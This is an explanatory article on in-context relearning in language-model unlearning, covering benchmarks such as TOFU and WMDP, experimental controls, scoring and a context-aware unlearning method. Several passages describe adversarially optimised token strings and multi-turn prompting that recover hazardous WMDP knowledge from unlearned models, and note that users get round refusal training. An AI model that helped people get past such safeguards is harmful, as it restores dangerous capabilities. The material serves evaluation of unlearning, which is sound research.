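# In-context relearning: how language models recover unlearned knowledge from documents, hints and examples in the prompt

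## What does it mean for a model to unlearn something and then relearn it from its prompt?

Machine unlearning alters a trained model so that it loses some chosen knowledge and keeps the rest. Researchers usually test unlearning in large language models by asking direct questions about the removed subject, with nothing else in the prompt, and measuring how often the model still answers correctly. Real prompts often also include documents, search results, earlier turns of a conversation or a few worked examples, and a model that fails the question alone may answer it correctly when the prompt includes such text. In-context relearning is this improvement in performance on removed knowledge when relevant text is added to the prompt. It differs from relearning by fine-tuning, where someone restores the knowledge by training the model further.

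The score can rise for two reasons. Unlearning may have left the knowledge in the model, where a suitable cue brings it out again (resurfacing), or the prompt may have contained the answer, so the model only had to read it (supply). A correct answer gets the same score in both cases.

### Knowledge in the weights and knowledge in the prompt

A language model is a large collection of numbers, called weights, that turn a stretch of text into a probability for each possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Training adjusts the weights until the predictions fit the training text, and in the process the weights come to store some of the facts in that text. In *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge*, Augenstein (2026) uses the term "parametric knowledge" for what a model acquires in training and carries in its weights. This knowledge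 lets a model name the capital of France when the prompt contains only the question.

A model's weights normally stay fixed after training, but the model can still work with text it wasn't trained on. As a transformer, the standard design for language models, processes a prompt, it computes vectors for each token and caches them, then uses the cache to process every later token. *Complementary Roles of Activation and Parametric Memory in Few-Shot Learning* (2026) calls this cache activation memory, in contrast to parametric memory, which is stored in the weights. The model can therefore use a fact in the cache to answer a question without any change to its weights. In-context learning is the general term for this use of information or examples in the prompt.

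In ordinary use, a model's answers can draw on both its training and its prompt. *KScope* (2025) tested nine models on four sets of questions and found that a supporting passage raised the share of consistently correct answers for every model on every set, although with a passage a model's answers sometimes looked like random guesses. Augenstein describes studies in which models ignored passages that conflicted with their training. Augenstein also describes the odd result that a doctored passage shifted models' answers more easily on facts that never change than on facts that change regularly. So even before any unlearning, a correct answer given with a document in the prompt may not have come from the document.

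### What unlearning asks for

Unlearning starts by dividing the data into a forget set, which contains the material to remove, and a retain set, on which the model should perform as well as before. The cleanest method is to discard the original model and train a new one on the retain set alone.

*Position* (Yoon, Jun and No, 2026) defines exact unlearning formally. Training involves chance, so the same data can yield many slightly different models. An unlearning procedure is exact if the models it produces follow the same probability distribution as models retrained without the forget set. Approximate unlearning requires only that the two distributions lie within a stated tolerance of each other, under a stated measure of distance, which may compare the models' weights or only their behaviour. Both definitions compare the unlearned model with a never-trained model, meaning one that was never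 trained on the forget set.

Exact unlearning usually takes too much computation to be practical. Eldan and Russinovich (2023), in *Who's Harry Potter?*, report that training Meta's Llama-2-7B took more than 184,000 GPU-hours, while their own approximate unlearning method took about one. Nearly all practical methods are also approximate. They train the original model a little further to damage the chosen knowledge, and the result is called the unlearned model.

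The extra training usually has a two-part objective, which *Causal Routing for Unlearning* (2026) writes as a sum to minimize. The forget term is a loss on the forget set that falls as the model gets worse at the unwanted material. The retain term is an ordinary training loss on the retain set, which falls as the model gets better at that material, and a multiplier sets how much retention counts relative to forgetting. Leaving out the retain term is risky. In *Negative Preference Optimization*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) trained a model with only the simplest forget term, and its general usefulness quickly dropped to zero and its output turned to gibberish.

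Neither term covers prompts in which the removed fact reappears. What an unlearned model does with such a prompt is therefore a side effect of training aimed at something else, and it can differ from method to method. Four methods come up again and again:

- Gradient ascent runs training in reverse on the forget set, raising the prediction error there instead of lowering it.
- Negative preference optimization (NPO), from Zhang and colleagues, treats the forget-set answers as examples of bad responses and pushes less hard on each one as its probability falls.
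- RMU, which Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, introduced, pushes the model's internal activations off course on text about the unwanted subject and holds the model near its original state on harmless text.
- UNDIAL, from Dong, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *UNDIAL*, trains the model to imitate its own predictions with the score of each unwanted token marked down.

Researchers disagree about what unlearning should achieve. In *Large Language Model Unlearning*, one of the first papers on the subject, Yao, Xu and Liu (2023) aimed for outputs as different as possible from the unwanted ones, and accepted blank space or nonsense strings. Yoon and colleagues would reserve the word "unlearning" for tasks that have a precisely specified forget set and are judged against a retrained model. They class much of the rest as suppression, editing or refusal, but the broader use of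 the word is still common.

The stricter definition is useful for studying relearning because it settles what an unlearned model should do with a passage on the removed subject. A model never trained on that subject treats the passage like any other unfamiliar text and, if it is good at reading comprehension, answers from it. An unlearned model must do the same to match it. If it replies with blank space, it fails by this standard, even if its forgetting score is good.

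### Why people want removal

One motive for unlearning is privacy law. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation and the California Consumer Privacy Act give people a right to have personal data deleted, and a model can memorise such data. Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *TOFU*, give the example of a private person who appears in a single Wikipedia article and does not want a chatbot to answer questions about them. Another motive is copyright. Writers have sued OpenAI and Meta over training on their books, and a developer might want to remove a book from a finished model without paying to train a new one.

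The third motive is safety. A model might help someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network, and training it to refuse such requests is a weak defence because users find prompts that get round the refusal. Li and colleagues argue that unlearning still protects in that case, because the model lacks the hazardous knowledge. Resurfacing would undercut that argument, since the user would again need only the right prompt.

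Supply is harder to judge, because the judgment depends on why the material was removed. Peng, Afshar and colleagues (2025), in *Forget to Know, Remember to Use*, consider material that is harmless but protected, such as a chapter of a copyrighted book or a user's own records. The law may require its removal from the weights, but a user who pastes it into the prompt can fairly expect the model to work with it. Peng and colleagues call this ability contextual utility and count its loss as damage. *UnUnlearning* (2024) treats the same ability as a problem for content control. It defines "ununlearning" as the use of in-context learning to give a model knowledge that it has lost or never had, and notes that even exact unlearning offers no protection, since a model retrained without a dangerous recipe can still follow one that a user supplies. The definition deliberately covers both resurfacing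 and supply, which makes sense if the only concern is harmful output, but finding out whether unlearning removed anything requires telling the two apart.

### The test beds

Most of the experiments use one of four set-ups.

The oldest is the Who's Harry Potter model. Eldan and Russinovich fine-tuned the chat version of Llama-2-7B to continue text about Rowling's characters as if it had not been trained on the books. The resulting model generated text in which Harry's two best friends were a talking cat and a dragon. Its familiarity score for the books, measured on 300 test prompts, fell from 0.290 to 0.007.

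TOFU, by Maini and colleagues, consists of 200 invented authors with 20 question-and-answer pairs each, all written by GPT-4. Researchers fine-tune a model on all 4,000 pairs and then try to make it forget some of the authors. *Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (2026) gives the standard forget sets as 2, 10 or 20 authors (40, 200 or 400 pairs). Because the authors are invented, the model's earlier training data cannot contain these facts.

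WMDP, short for Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, is a set of 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemical security. Li and colleagues chose questions close to dangerous knowledge without publishing the most dangerous parts, so a score is only a proxy for the ability to do harm. Each question lists four options, so random guessing gets about a quarter of the questions right, and the correct answer always appears in the prompt.

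*MUSE* (Shi, Lee and colleagues, 2024) tests how well models unlearn either BBC news articles or the Harry Potter books. It checks six properties, including whether the model still reproduces the text word for word, whether it can answer questions about it, and whether an outsider could detect that the text was in the training data. For the books, the retain set is a fan wiki about the same fictional world, so the model is supposed to keep a lot of closely related knowledge.

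Dorna, Mekala and colleagues (2025) point out in *OpenUnlearning* that these tasks begin differently. In TOFU and MUSE, researchers fine-tune the model on the knowledge before trying to remove it. WMDP and the Harry Potter experiment start from existing models whose training data nobody outside the developer can fully inspect. Making a comparison model that never learned the knowledge takes little compute in TOFU, where researchers only repeat the fine-tuning without the forgotten authors, but a great deal when the knowledge came from the original training.

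That comparison matters because zero is often the wrong target. TOFU and MUSE both use ROUGE, which measures how much of a reference answer's wording the model reproduces. On questions about authors in the TOFU dataset, Llama-2-7B scored 0.364 before it was fine-tuned on them and 0.985 afterwards. It got the first score by repeating the question and guessing plausibly, so a model that has unlearned the authors should score about 0.36, not near zero.

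### Three kinds of supplied text

Suppose that TOFU, whose authors are all fictional, included one named Marit Oyelaran. She comes from Tromsø in northern Norway and writes historical mysteries, and her father was a lighthouse keeper. The original model has learned her 20 question-and-answer pairs. When asked what her father did for a living, the unlearned model answers that he was a schoolteacher. Someone then adds text to the prompt and asks again.

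| Kind of text | What stands before the question |
|---|---|
| Answer-bearing context | "Marit Oyelaran grew up in Tromsø, where her father kept the lighthouse and her mother ran a pharmacy." |
| Related context | "Marit Oyelaran, who comes from Tromsø, writes historical mysteries. Her best-known novel is *The Salt Ledger*." |
| Few-shot examples | "Where does Marit Oyelaran come from? Tromsø. What does Marit Oyelaran write? Historical mysteries." |

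Answer-bearing context states the removed fact or lets a reader get it directly from the text. A test is open-book if the prompt includes such a passage and closed-book if it doesn't. If the unlearned model answers "a lighthouse keeper" in the open-book test, it has shown only contextual utility. A model never trained on anything about Oyelaran could have given the same answer, so the answer is no evidence that her biography survives in the weights.

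Related context, such as a summary or partial hint, concerns the removed subject but leaves out the tested answer. The sample passage doesn't mention the father, so "a lighthouse keeper" must come either from the weights or from a guess. A guess is plausible here, because a reader who knows only that the family lived on an Arctic coast will think of lighthouses and fishing boats sooner than banks. Other completions are too unusual to guess. Eldan and Russinovich gave a model they had trained to forget Harry Potter a sentence that broke off just before the wizarding world's insult for people with non-magical parents, and it supplied "Mudblood". This is a very clear case of resurfacing, because the word appeared nowhere in the prompt. The two researchers also warned that even a slight hint might set off a run of related completions, because the subject is so widespread in training data.

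Few-shot examples are defined by their form, as question-and-answer pairs placed before the tested question. *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) distinguishes tasks in which the model must work from a supplied paragraph from tasks such as matching countries to capitals, where the query and the model's own knowledge are enough. In the capitals case, the examples establish a pattern, and the next answer has to come from the weights. The pairs about Oyelaran work in this way, but they may have two effects. They put true facts about her back in the context, and they show that questions of this type get short, direct answers, which could be enough to overcome evasiveness that unlearning trained into the model. Pairs about an author from the retain set would have only the second effect. If a pair mentions the lighthouse, it is answer-bearing context, even though it is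 laid out as a few-shot example.

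## How can recovered knowledge be told apart from text read off the prompt?

Suppose an unlearned model answers 30 per cent of a set of questions correctly, and 55 per cent after reading a passage on the removed subject. The passage states some of the answers, and it may also help the model rule out wrong ones or show it what sort of answer to give. A model never trained on the subject could benefit in the same ways, so the rise alone is weak evidence that any knowledge survived.

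Research on relearning by fine-tuning has already had trouble with retraining text that states the test answers. In *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024) point out that an earlier experiment retrained an unlearned model on the first three Harry Potter books, which directly answer some of the test questions, such as who Harry's friends are. The model could have learned those answers from the books instead of recovering them.

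Removing wrong options can raise a model's multiple-choice score a lot even if it knows none of the answers. Pan and Wang (2026), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of LLM Unlearning Robustness under Multi-Turn Interaction*, unlearned WMDP's biology material from Llama-3-8B-Instruct and then tested it on the multiple-choice questions. Whenever its first answer was wrong, they told it so, removed that option and asked again. Blind guessing would get 25 per cent right on the first try and a third of the remaining 75 per cent on the second, for a total of 50. After unlearning with RMU, the score rose from 26.9 to 53.8 per cent. Blind guessing on the second try would have raised it to 51.2, so guessing could explain most of the rise. After gradient ascent with a retain term, the score rose from 25.7 to 75.3, about 25 points more than guessing explains. Surviving knowledge probably accounts for much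 of that excess, but perhaps not all, since even the original model got 49 per cent of its second tries right, compared with the third expected from guessing.

Some prompts may carry information that a reader wouldn't notice. Attackers can search by computer for a string of tokens, often gibberish, that gets a model to answer when placed before a question. Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, examined one such attack, in which a 100-token string raised an unlearned model's accuracy to nearly 55 per cent on WMDP's roughly 1,300 biology questions. Recording which of four options is right takes 2 bits, so recording the answers to 55 per cent of the questions would take about 1,430 bits. A hundred tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000 can hold at most about 1,500 bits, so the string was long enough to encode those answers. But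 the attackers had optimised it on fewer than ten questions, and it isn't obvious how the answers to the rest would have got into it.

Feng and colleagues trained a small Llama model on the test questions until it overfitted, used seven of the questions to optimise a string against that model, and then gave the string to a copy without the extra training. The copy's score rose from 39.9 to 53.8 per cent. This copy had not undergone unlearning, so the rise wasn't recovery. The rise may not reflect knowledge of biology either, because when they tested the attack on an unlearned model, it scored 53.9 per cent when it picked a letter and 26.3 per cent when it had to write the answer out. They recommend that researchers publish an "injection budget", an estimate of how much information a test puts into the model.

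*Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2025) describes an unlearned model that got a question wrong because it ignored the word "Northern". When instructed to focus on "How" and "Northern", both already in the question, the model answered correctly. The instruction added no new fact, but pointing out the key word might also improve the guess of a model never trained on the fact.

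### The controls

The original model should receive the same context as the unlearned one, to show how much the context helps or hurts a model that has the knowledge. If a passage lowers the original model's score but leaves the unlearned model's score unchanged, the unchanged score isn't evidence that the knowledge was removed.

The most important comparison is with a model that was never trained on the forget set but is given the same context, because any improvement it shows comes from the prompt. Hu and colleagues ran a fine-tuning version of this control. They took a model that had never seen TOFU, fine-tuned it on their relearning text, and tested whether it could produce the missing book titles. It scored 0 per cent both before and after fine-tuning, so the text alone wasn't enough to produce the titles.

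A control model that was never trained on the tested facts can still improve. Feng and colleagues wrote ten multiple-choice questions about each TOFU author and trained Phi-1.5, which was released before TOFU existed, on 100, 200 or 500 of them. Its accuracy improved on held-out questions, even though facts about one invented author shouldn't help answer questions about another. They conclude that the questions share accidental patterns. Without this control, the same improvement in an unlearned model would look like relearning.

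To get such a control for knowledge from the original training, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some on data from which they had filtered text on dangerous biology. To check that the filtered models weren't just worse at multiple choice, they trained a filtered and an unfiltered model further on almost 99,000 multiple-choice documents. Both models gained about 2 points on the biology questions, and the filtered model stayed well behind.

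An irrelevant passage of the same length as the relevant text shows how prompt length alone affects the model. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) reports that performance fell by 13.9 to 85 per cent as inputs grew, even when the models could retrieve everything they needed. The type of filler also matters. In *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, Liu (2026) tested a small Qwen model on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. The model scored 59.1 per cent with no filler and 57.5 with filler text that brought the prompt to 4,096 tokens. Hiding the filler from the model's attention lowered the score to 53.9, and padding with whitespace lowered it to 36.0. Compared with whitespace padding, even irrelevant text would appear to help by more than 20 points.

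Liu also found that models get much worse at finding a fact in the prompt when the prompt also contains a different answer to the same question. Statements that only had the same form did little damage. For a question about Marit Oyelaran's father, a passage about another author's father should therefore be a fair control, but a passage that gives her father a different job would not be. Liu's retrieval tests covered only facts in the prompt and models of at most 3 billion parameters, so applying the result to facts stored in the weights is a reasonable guess.

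An irrelevant passage can also raise scores. Pan and Wang separately varied the subject and format of the conversation before the test question, and their unlearned Llama models improved even after open-ended questions on an unrelated subject. That conversation contained no answers to the test, so the knowledge may still have come from the weights, and almost any conversation may be enough to recover it. An irrelevant passage therefore shows whether the subject of the context matters, not whether the answers came from the prompt.

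Finally, researchers have to check the context for leaked answers. Searching for the answer's exact words misses paraphrases. Hu and colleagues gave GPT-4 each question with their relearning text and told it to rewrite the text without anything that contained the answer. This can catch paraphrases but may miss passages that only make the answer easy to guess, which is another reason to run the never-trained model.

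When the prompt is meant to contain the answer, researchers can replace that answer with a false one. *Encode Once, Answer Many* (2026), a study of loading documents into a model, edits passages to contradict facts the model already knows. It counts a reply that matches the edit as read from the document, and one that matches the original fact as prior knowledge. If a passage said that Oyelaran's father was a baker and the unlearned model still answered "a lighthouse keeper", the answer would almost certainly have come from its weights. The answer "a baker" would be much weaker evidence that the model had lost the fact, because a model can retain a fact and still repeat what the passage says.

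A related design compares scores on true and invented passages. *MemoReason* (2026) explains that the two need to match closely, because otherwise a gap in scores might only reflect a difference in difficulty. Some earlier benchmarks compared invented passages with a different set of factual ones, and others rewrote the passages in ways that could move the evidence or change the reasoning required.

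### Subtracting what the prompt supplied

Let A(c) be a model's accuracy with context c, and A(0) its accuracy without context. The model's gain is A(c) − A(0). The never-trained model's gain estimates what the prompt supplied, and any further gain in the unlearned model estimates resurfacing:

resurfacing ≈ (gain of the unlearned model) − (gain of the never-trained model)

The figures below are invented. The last column corrects for chance on four-option questions. If a model knows a share k of the answers and guesses the rest at random, its accuracy is k + (1 − k)/4, so k = (accuracy − 25)/75 when accuracy is in per cent.

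| Invented example, per cent | Without context | With context | Gain | Gain corrected for chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unlearned model | 30 | 55 | 25 | 33.3 |
| Never-trained model | 30 | 50 | 20 | 26.7 |
| Difference | 0 | 5 | 5 | 6.7 |

Reading the prompt accounts for 20 points of the unlearned model's 25-point gain, and resurfaced knowledge accounts for the other 5. Correcting for guessing makes every gain a third larger but can't change which model gained more, because the 25 points expected from guessing cancel out when one score is subtracted from another. The correction matters more for single scores, since an accuracy of 30 per cent corresponds to knowing under 7 per cent of the answers.

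Five points is also a small difference to measure. The estimate combines four scores, each with its own sampling error. With 400 questions, the size of TOFU's largest standard forget set, the standard error is nearly 5 points if the four errors are independent. Asking both models the same questions usually reduces this error, but a result like this one would still need a larger test.

### What the subtraction assumes

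The calculation assumes that both models read equally well, but Peng and colleagues found that unlearning often damages a model's ability to use removed information, even when the prompt states the answer. Suppose the never-trained model gains 20 points from reading a passage, while the unlearned model gains 10 from reading and 10 from resurfacing. Both gain 20 points, so the subtraction gives zero and misses the resurfacing. A reading test on a neutral subject might not reveal the problem, since the damage may affect only the removed subject. A better test would use made-up facts about the removed subject, which neither model can have learned in training.

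Measures that compare gains can hide this damage. Dorna and colleagues tested metrics by retraining models on the forget set. They divided the never-trained model's gain by the unlearned model's and capped the result at 1. In the invented example, the never-trained model gains 20 and the unlearned model gains 25, so the ratio is 0.8. If the unlearned model had gained only 10, the ratio would be 2, which the cap would reduce to a perfect score of 1. Lee, Kim and Jo (2026), in *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching*, replace the ratio with a symmetric formula, 1 minus the difference between the two gains divided by their sum. This gives 0.89 when the unlearned model gains 25 and 0.67 when it gains 10, so it penalises gains that are too small as well as those that are too large.

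The two models should also have similar scores without context. An unlearned model that answers with gibberish can score far below a never-trained one, and a passage that only makes its answers coherent again will produce a large gain without restoring any facts. In that case, it's safer to directly compare the two models' scores with context. If a passage states every answer, both models may get nearly everything right, which would hide any recovered knowledge. The subtraction works best with related context, from which the never-trained model gains little.

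### Guessable questions

Blind guessing is often the wrong baseline. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46 per cent on WMDP's biology questions. They also found that three language models scored between 50 and 55 per cent when given the answer options without the questions. All three models answered the same 405 questions correctly, 32 per cent of the set, compared with about 20 questions expected if they had guessed blindly and independently.

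Correct answers to these 405 questions account for much of the apparent knowledge in some scores. A model trained on unfiltered data got 73.3 per cent of them right, but 43.2 per cent of the remaining 868. The most strictly filtered model scored 39.9 per cent on the full set and 34.7 per cent on the 868. Guessable questions therefore explain part of the gap between its full-set score and the 25 per cent expected from random guessing. The rest could reflect other shortcuts, general biology or text that slipped through the filter, so the gap is a poor measure of how much dangerous biology the model still knew.

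A shortcut that works equally well with and without context doesn't affect the gain in accuracy from adding context. But the shortcut inflates the gain when the context teaches it, for example through worked examples in which the right answer is usually the longest. O'Brien and colleagues may have seen something similar when they altered their filtered models' internal activations, using changes optimised on 32 held-out questions. Accuracy rose on multiple choice but not when the model had to judge each answer without seeing the others, and they suspect that the model had learned general tricks for multiple choice. Judging each answer separately stops the model from comparing options, but it also excludes 197 questions that make no sense without that comparison.

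### Unreliable scores

A(0) can be wrong too. If a test without context fails to detect knowledge that the model would readily give, any later rise will look like relearning. Cho, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Reference-Specific Unlearning Metrics Can Hide the Truth*, give an example using TOFU's forget quality, which compares the probabilities that an unlearned and a never-trained model assign to set answers. The ideal score is 0. Gradient ascent on 1 per cent of TOFU improved the score from −20.73 to −5.03, yet the model still recited the supposedly forgotten answers word for word. The standard score uses paraphrased answers, and it fell to −31.05 when the original wording was used instead.

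Dorna and colleagues tested 12 such metrics on 30 models trained with the forget set and 30 trained without it. For each metric, they calculated the probability that a model with the knowledge would outscore one without it, where 0.5 is chance. ROUGE, which measures overlap in wording, scored 0.79, while extraction strength, one of the better measures of memorised text, scored 0.92. Lee and colleagues ran a similar test of 20 metrics, in which ROUGE scored 0.72. A modest rise in ROUGE after adding context is therefore doubtful evidence that a model has the knowledge, even before considering where its answers came from.

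Changing the question format doesn't always help. *Open-MMUnlearning* (2026) ran the same kind of test on a model that handles images as well as text, and both fill-in-the-blank and classification scores separated trained from untrained models relatively poorly.

Lee and colleagues got their best result, 0.97, with a test that copies the unlearned model's internal activations into the original model, one layer at a time, just before the original model produces the fact. If the original model can still produce it, the copied activations carried the knowledge. They repeat this with a model never trained on the fact to establish how much the original model's prediction should worsen when the knowledge is missing, then score the unlearned model from 0 (intact) to 1 (erased). The test needs no helpful passage, so the model can't be reading the answer from one. It requires the original model, a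 model never trained on the fact, and access to their internals. The comparison of metrics covered only TOFU and a 1-billion-parameter Llama.

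## Can an unlearned model use a passage that contains the answer?

The simplest context to study is a passage that states the removed fact. Peng and colleagues found that unlearned models often can't answer from such a passage, although they should be able to, since a model never trained on the fact could. All six unlearning methods they tested damaged this ability, called contextual utility, and three of the methods nearly destroyed it in one of the two models. Adding a term to the training objective restored nearly all of the lost ability, but they trained that term on the same passages they used for testing.

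When the passage is in the prompt, a correct answer is weak evidence about what knowledge remains in the unlearned model's weights. A wrong answer is more informative if the original model answers correctly from the same prompt, because unlearning must then have damaged the model's ability to use the passage.

### The test

Peng and colleagues tested two models, Google's Gemma-2B-IT and Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, on TOFU's invented authors. Most of their results concern a forget set of 200 questions about 10 authors, 5 per cent of the total. The six methods were gradient ascent, NPO, RMU, UNDIAL, gradient difference and direct preference optimization (DPO). Gradient difference adds a retain term to gradient ascent, and DPO trains the model to prefer a refusal to the forgotten answer. The team ran each method for 20 passes over the forget set instead of TOFU's usual five, to give it time to settle.

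The researchers asked each question in two ways. In Direct QA, the prompt contained only the question. In Contextual QA, the prompt also contained TOFU's own answer to that question, word for word, with an instruction to answer from this context. This made Contextual QA a very easy reading test, since a model could get full marks by copying the context.

They scored the answers with ROUGE-L and with a judge model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which gave an answer 1 if it had the same essential facts as the reference and 0 otherwise. A human grader agreed with the judge on 117 of 120 sampled answers. The judge's scores are safer to rely on. In a later test on a different dataset, NPO's closed-book answers scored 0.79 on ROUGE-L but 0 with the judge, presumably because the model reproduced the sentence around each fact but got the fact wrong.

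On Gemma, unlearning lowered the Contextual QA score by 15.5 to 100 per cent relative to the original model. Gradient ascent, gradient difference and RMU all brought the score close to zero. On Qwen, UNDIAL did little harm to the score, while the other five methods lowered it by 13.4 to 100 per cent. The same pattern appeared on Gemma when the forget set was 1 or 10 per cent of the authors.

One of the questions asks where Hina Ameen, an invented writer on geology, grew up and how that might have influenced her writing. According to the passage in the prompt, she grew up in Karachi, surrounded by a rich and diverse landscape. After NPO, Gemma answered that she grew up in Tokyo. After RMU, it repeated the letters "sb" over and over. After UNDIAL, it got Karachi right but added that her mother was an environmental scientist, which the passage doesn't mention, and the researchers marked the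 answer wrong. A user would notice at once that the RMU model was broken, but one who hadn't checked the passage might well believe the Tokyo answer because it is fluent and plausible.

### A third term in the objective

Peng and colleagues attribute the damage to the forget term, which penalises the model for producing certain content. The usual two-part objective doesn't limit this penalty to prompts without a passage. They argue that RMU is affected most because it scrambles the model's internal representation of the forgotten text wherever that text appears.

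Their remedy, which they call context-aware unlearning, adds a third term. With slightly simplified symbols, training minimises

J(w) = −λ₁F(w) + λ₂R(w) + λ₃C(w)

- w stands for the model's weights.
- F(w) and R(w) are the losses on the forget set and the retain set, as in the usual objective. The minus sign means that training pushes the first one up, and methods such as RMU put their own forget term there.
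- C(w) is the new context term, which measures how far the model's predictions have moved from the original model's when the passage is in the prompt.
- λ₁, λ₂ and λ₃ are fixed numbers that set how much each term counts.

The context term is an average over the forget set:

C(w) = average over all pairs (q, c) of KL( p(· | q, c) ‖ p₀(· | q, c) )

Here q is a question and c is the passage that answers it. p(· | q, c) is the next-token probability distribution of the model being trained, given both, and p₀ is the original model's distribution for the same prompt. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. It is the sum, over all possible tokens, of the logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities, weighted by the probability under p.

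Suppose only two words could follow "Hina Ameen grew up in", and the original model, with the passage in its prompt, gives Karachi 90 per cent and Tokyo 10 per cent. If the unlearned model reverses those figures, the divergence is 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.9) + 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.1), or about 1.76. If it gives Karachi 80 per cent and Tokyo 20 per cent, the divergence falls to about 0.04, and it is zero when the two models agree exactly. Lowering C therefore moves the unlearned model's prediction back towards Karachi, but only for prompts that contain the passage.

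The developer pairs every question in the forget set with its passage, runs the original model on each pair and stores its predictions. Unlearning then proceeds as usual with the extra term. The model is trained to give a bad answer when a question appears alone and the original model's answer when the passage is included. Since the original model doesn't change, it only has to run on the pairs once, so the method adds little computation to unlearning.

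Peng and colleagues first applied the term to NPO, RMU and UNDIAL. They then applied it on Gemma to DPO, gradient difference and two newer methods, PDU and SimNPO. PDU treats unlearning as a constrained optimisation problem, and SimNPO is a variant of NPO. The table gives the judge's scores, where 1 means every answer was correct.

| Model and method | Question only | Question only, term added | With passage | With passage, term added |
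|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, NPO | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.81 | 0.98 |
| Gemma, RMU | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.99 |
| Gemma, UNDIAL | 0.39 | 0.38 | 0.82 | 0.98 |
| Gemma, DPO | 0.14 | 0.19 | 0.56 | 0.86 |
| Gemma, gradient difference | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.95 |
| Gemma, PDU | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.98 |
| Gemma, SimNPO | 0.38 | 0.36 | 0.94 | 0.97 |
| Qwen, NPO | 0.14 | 0.20 | 0.84 | 0.95 |
| Qwen, RMU | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.97 |
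| Qwen, UNDIAL | 0.38 | 0.39 | 0.97 | 0.98 |

Without the added term, the methods that removed the most knowledge also left the model least able to use the passage. On Gemma, the three methods with a closed-book score of zero also scored zero with the passage, while UNDIAL and SimNPO, which left more than a third of the answers in place, scored highest with it. RMU with the added term shows that a model can forget thoroughly and still read about the subject, since it answers 1 per cent of the questions without the passage and 97 to 99 per cent with it.

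The repair does seem to make NPO forget somewhat less. Its closed-book score rose by 0.06 on both models, or about 12 more correct answers out of 200. A difference of that size could be chance in either model alone, but is less likely to be chance in both. The way the researchers chose λ₃ also made such a rise more likely. They tried six values for each method and, among those that kept the closed-book score within 0.06 of the standard method's, looked for the best contextual score and general usefulness. NPO ended up at that limit both times. They report that the exact value of λ₃ made little difference, and acknowledge that restoring contextual utility can slightly weaken forgetting. A dozen recovered answers could matter a lot for medical records, but hardly matter for one of the researchers' own examples, outdated tax rules that a user might paste in for historical comparison.

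General usefulness barely changed. Among the three main methods, RMU's score fell the most, from 0.60 to 0.57 on Gemma. The term also didn't fix RMU's strange closed-book behaviour. When Peng and colleagues asked the repaired Gemma model for the name of an author born in Kuwait City, without a passage, it produced a jumble of words such as "Kuwait" and "author". A model never trained on the forgotten data would have made a coherent guess, so the repaired model still behaves differently from one.

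### Passages outside the training data

The near-perfect scores come from the same 200 question-and-passage pairs, in the same format, that the researchers used to train the context term. A model could score well by learning those 200 responses, without regaining any general ability to use passages about the forgotten authors. The value of the repair therefore depends on how well the model handles passages it didn't see in training.

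Peng and colleagues manually rewrote one passage in two ways. The passage was about Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti, an author born in Kuwait City. One version was a paraphrase, and the other explained his given name, middle name and surname separately, so the model had to combine them. The RMU model produced gibberish for both versions, and the repaired model gave the right name each time. The result is encouraging, but the test covered only one question.

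They then ran larger tests on Gemma. To make the noisy passages, they had GPT-4o-mini expand each reference answer into a longer paragraph with extra and sometimes invented detail. One paragraph discusses Ameen's work on sediments and her book about the Earth's layers, and the model has to infer that her genre is geology. For the conflicting passages, they put the true sentence alongside one to five false ones that contradict it. The table shows the judge's score before and after adding the context term.

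| Method on Gemma | Exact passage | Noisy paragraph | One false statement | Five false statements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | 0.81 → 0.98 | 0.75 → 0.85 | 0.58 → 0.65 | 0.58 → 0.62 |
| RMU | 0.00 → 0.99 | 0.01 → 0.61 | 0.01 → 0.65 | 0.01 → 0.35 |
| UNDIAL | 0.82 → 0.98 | 0.70 → 0.87 | 0.60 → 0.85 | 0.60 → 0.82 |

The noisy paragraphs are the best evidence that the repair extends beyond the training passages, because their wording is new for every question. RMU's rise from 0.01 to 0.61 can't come from memorised passages alone. But 0.61 is still far below 0.99. Some paragraphs may be too vague for any model to answer the question, or the repair may work less well on unfamiliar text. The comparison doesn't include the original model's score on the same paragraphs, which would help to distinguish between these explanations.

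The other methods offer a rough substitute. With no passage, the repaired NPO and UNDIAL models could answer about 26 and 36 per cent of the questions, against 3 per cent for RMU, so more of their correct answers with a passage could have come from memory. If memory and reading succeed independently, reading alone would account for about 80 per cent of the questions for NPO, 79 per cent for UNDIAL and 59 per cent for RMU. The close agreement between NPO and UNDIAL suggests that about four-fifths of the paragraphs were clear enough to answer from. The repaired RMU model apparently still failed on about a quarter of those. Independence is a crude assumption, but RMU's repair seems partly tied to the passages it was trained on.

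The results with conflicting passages are harder to interpret. A reader who had never heard of Hina Ameen, and who found one sentence placing her childhood in Karachi and another placing it in Lagos, would have no good reason to prefer Karachi. Peng and colleagues nevertheless treat a high score as a sign of robustness, because the model picked out the correct evidence from the distractors. Random choice would be right half the time with one false statement and about 17 per cent of the time with five. In those two conditions, the repaired UNDIAL model scored 0.85 and 0.82, and the repaired RMU model scored 0.65 and 0.35.

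Something must have helped these models choose the true sentence. It may have stood out by its position, or its wording may have fitted the question better. Knowledge of the authors may have survived in the weights and guided the choice, which would be resurfacing. Or the context term may have taught the model to recognise the true sentences, since the model was trained on exactly those sentences. Giving the same prompts to a never-trained model would show how much position and wording contributed. If that model scored near chance, which is 17 per cent with five false statements, UNDIAL's 0.82 would be evidence that the knowledge was still there, and the "robustness" would be a failure of unlearning.

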